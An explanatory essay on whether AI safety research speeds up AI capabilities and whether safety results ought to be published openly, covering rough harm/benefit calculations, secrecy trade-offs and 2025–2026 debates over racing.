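A rough calculation, apparently by Christiano, in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares the harm and benefit of safety research as a whole. It assumes that people working to prevent an AI catastrophe make up 1 to 10 percent of AI researchers, and that they speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would if they tried to. It also assumes that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Multiplying these numbers gives a harm equal to 1 to 10 percent of the benefit.

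The commenter thought critics mainly disputed the second number. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as capabilities researchers do, the harm rises to between 10 and 100 percent of the benefit. Some critics seemed to believe that good safety work helps capabilities ten times as much as ordinary capabilities research, in which case the harm is at least as large as the benefit.

Averages like these are more useful for choosing a research topic than for deciding whether to publish a finished result. Once the result is finished, the researcher knows whether the method makes a model noticeably more useful, and RLHF shows that a single method can be far from average. The calculation also leaves out what safety-minded people did besides safety research. Some of them helped start and staff the leading AI companies, and Christiano was more concerned about their work on training language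 models than about RLHF.

Another safety researcher used similar reasoning to defend open publication. If safety researchers are a tenth as numerous as capabilities researchers and equally able, they could speed up capabilities by at most about 10 percent, even if they all switched to capabilities work. If secrecy slowed safety research by half, that loss would far outweigh the capabilities progress it prevented. The weak point is that the researcher assumed the figure of one half. Researchers who share results privately with trusted colleagues might lose much less, though they would also get less criticism from outsiders. And while a good safety method stays secret, companies may settle on a worse one as the standard.

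Several people in these debates argue that a bare idea seldom helps capabilities, because laboratories already have more ideas than they can test and mostly don't know which ones work. Backpropagation and diffusion models fit this description. If demonstrations are harder to replace than ideas, tested code and impressive benchmark results may speed up capabilities more than the idea itself, even when another group is only weeks from publishing the same work. A researcher worried about this could explain the safety finding and leave out the engineering that makes the method profitable.

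### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can't find the flaws in a safeguard if a paper leaves out how it works. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "full transparency of methods", along with systematic attempts to break them and very cautious conclusions. Safety research tries to prevent rare disasters, and a good average result is little evidence that a method will do so. The need for outside scrutiny is a strong reason to publish the details of a safeguard that people will rely on, but a weaker reason to publish a trick that mainly makes a model more useful.

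A 2026 post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, raises a different concern about p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. The post's author thinks the weakest step may be the claim that caution slows companies down. The argument also applies only to safeguards that put a company at a disadvantage. Reckless companies have good reason to adopt a method like RLHF, which makes their products better, so the two concerns rarely apply to the same paper.

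Safety researchers disagree about whether to publish work that also advances capabilities. Some still want nearly all such results kept among trusted colleagues, and others think secrecy does more damage than the leaks it prevents. The more recent arguments are less about what one paper adds. *Against racing to AGI*, the 2026 post and the company heads' statement are mainly about the speed of the whole field and who would have to agree to change it. A researcher who holds back a method that others are about to publish delays it by perhaps a few weeks, unless the others hold back too.
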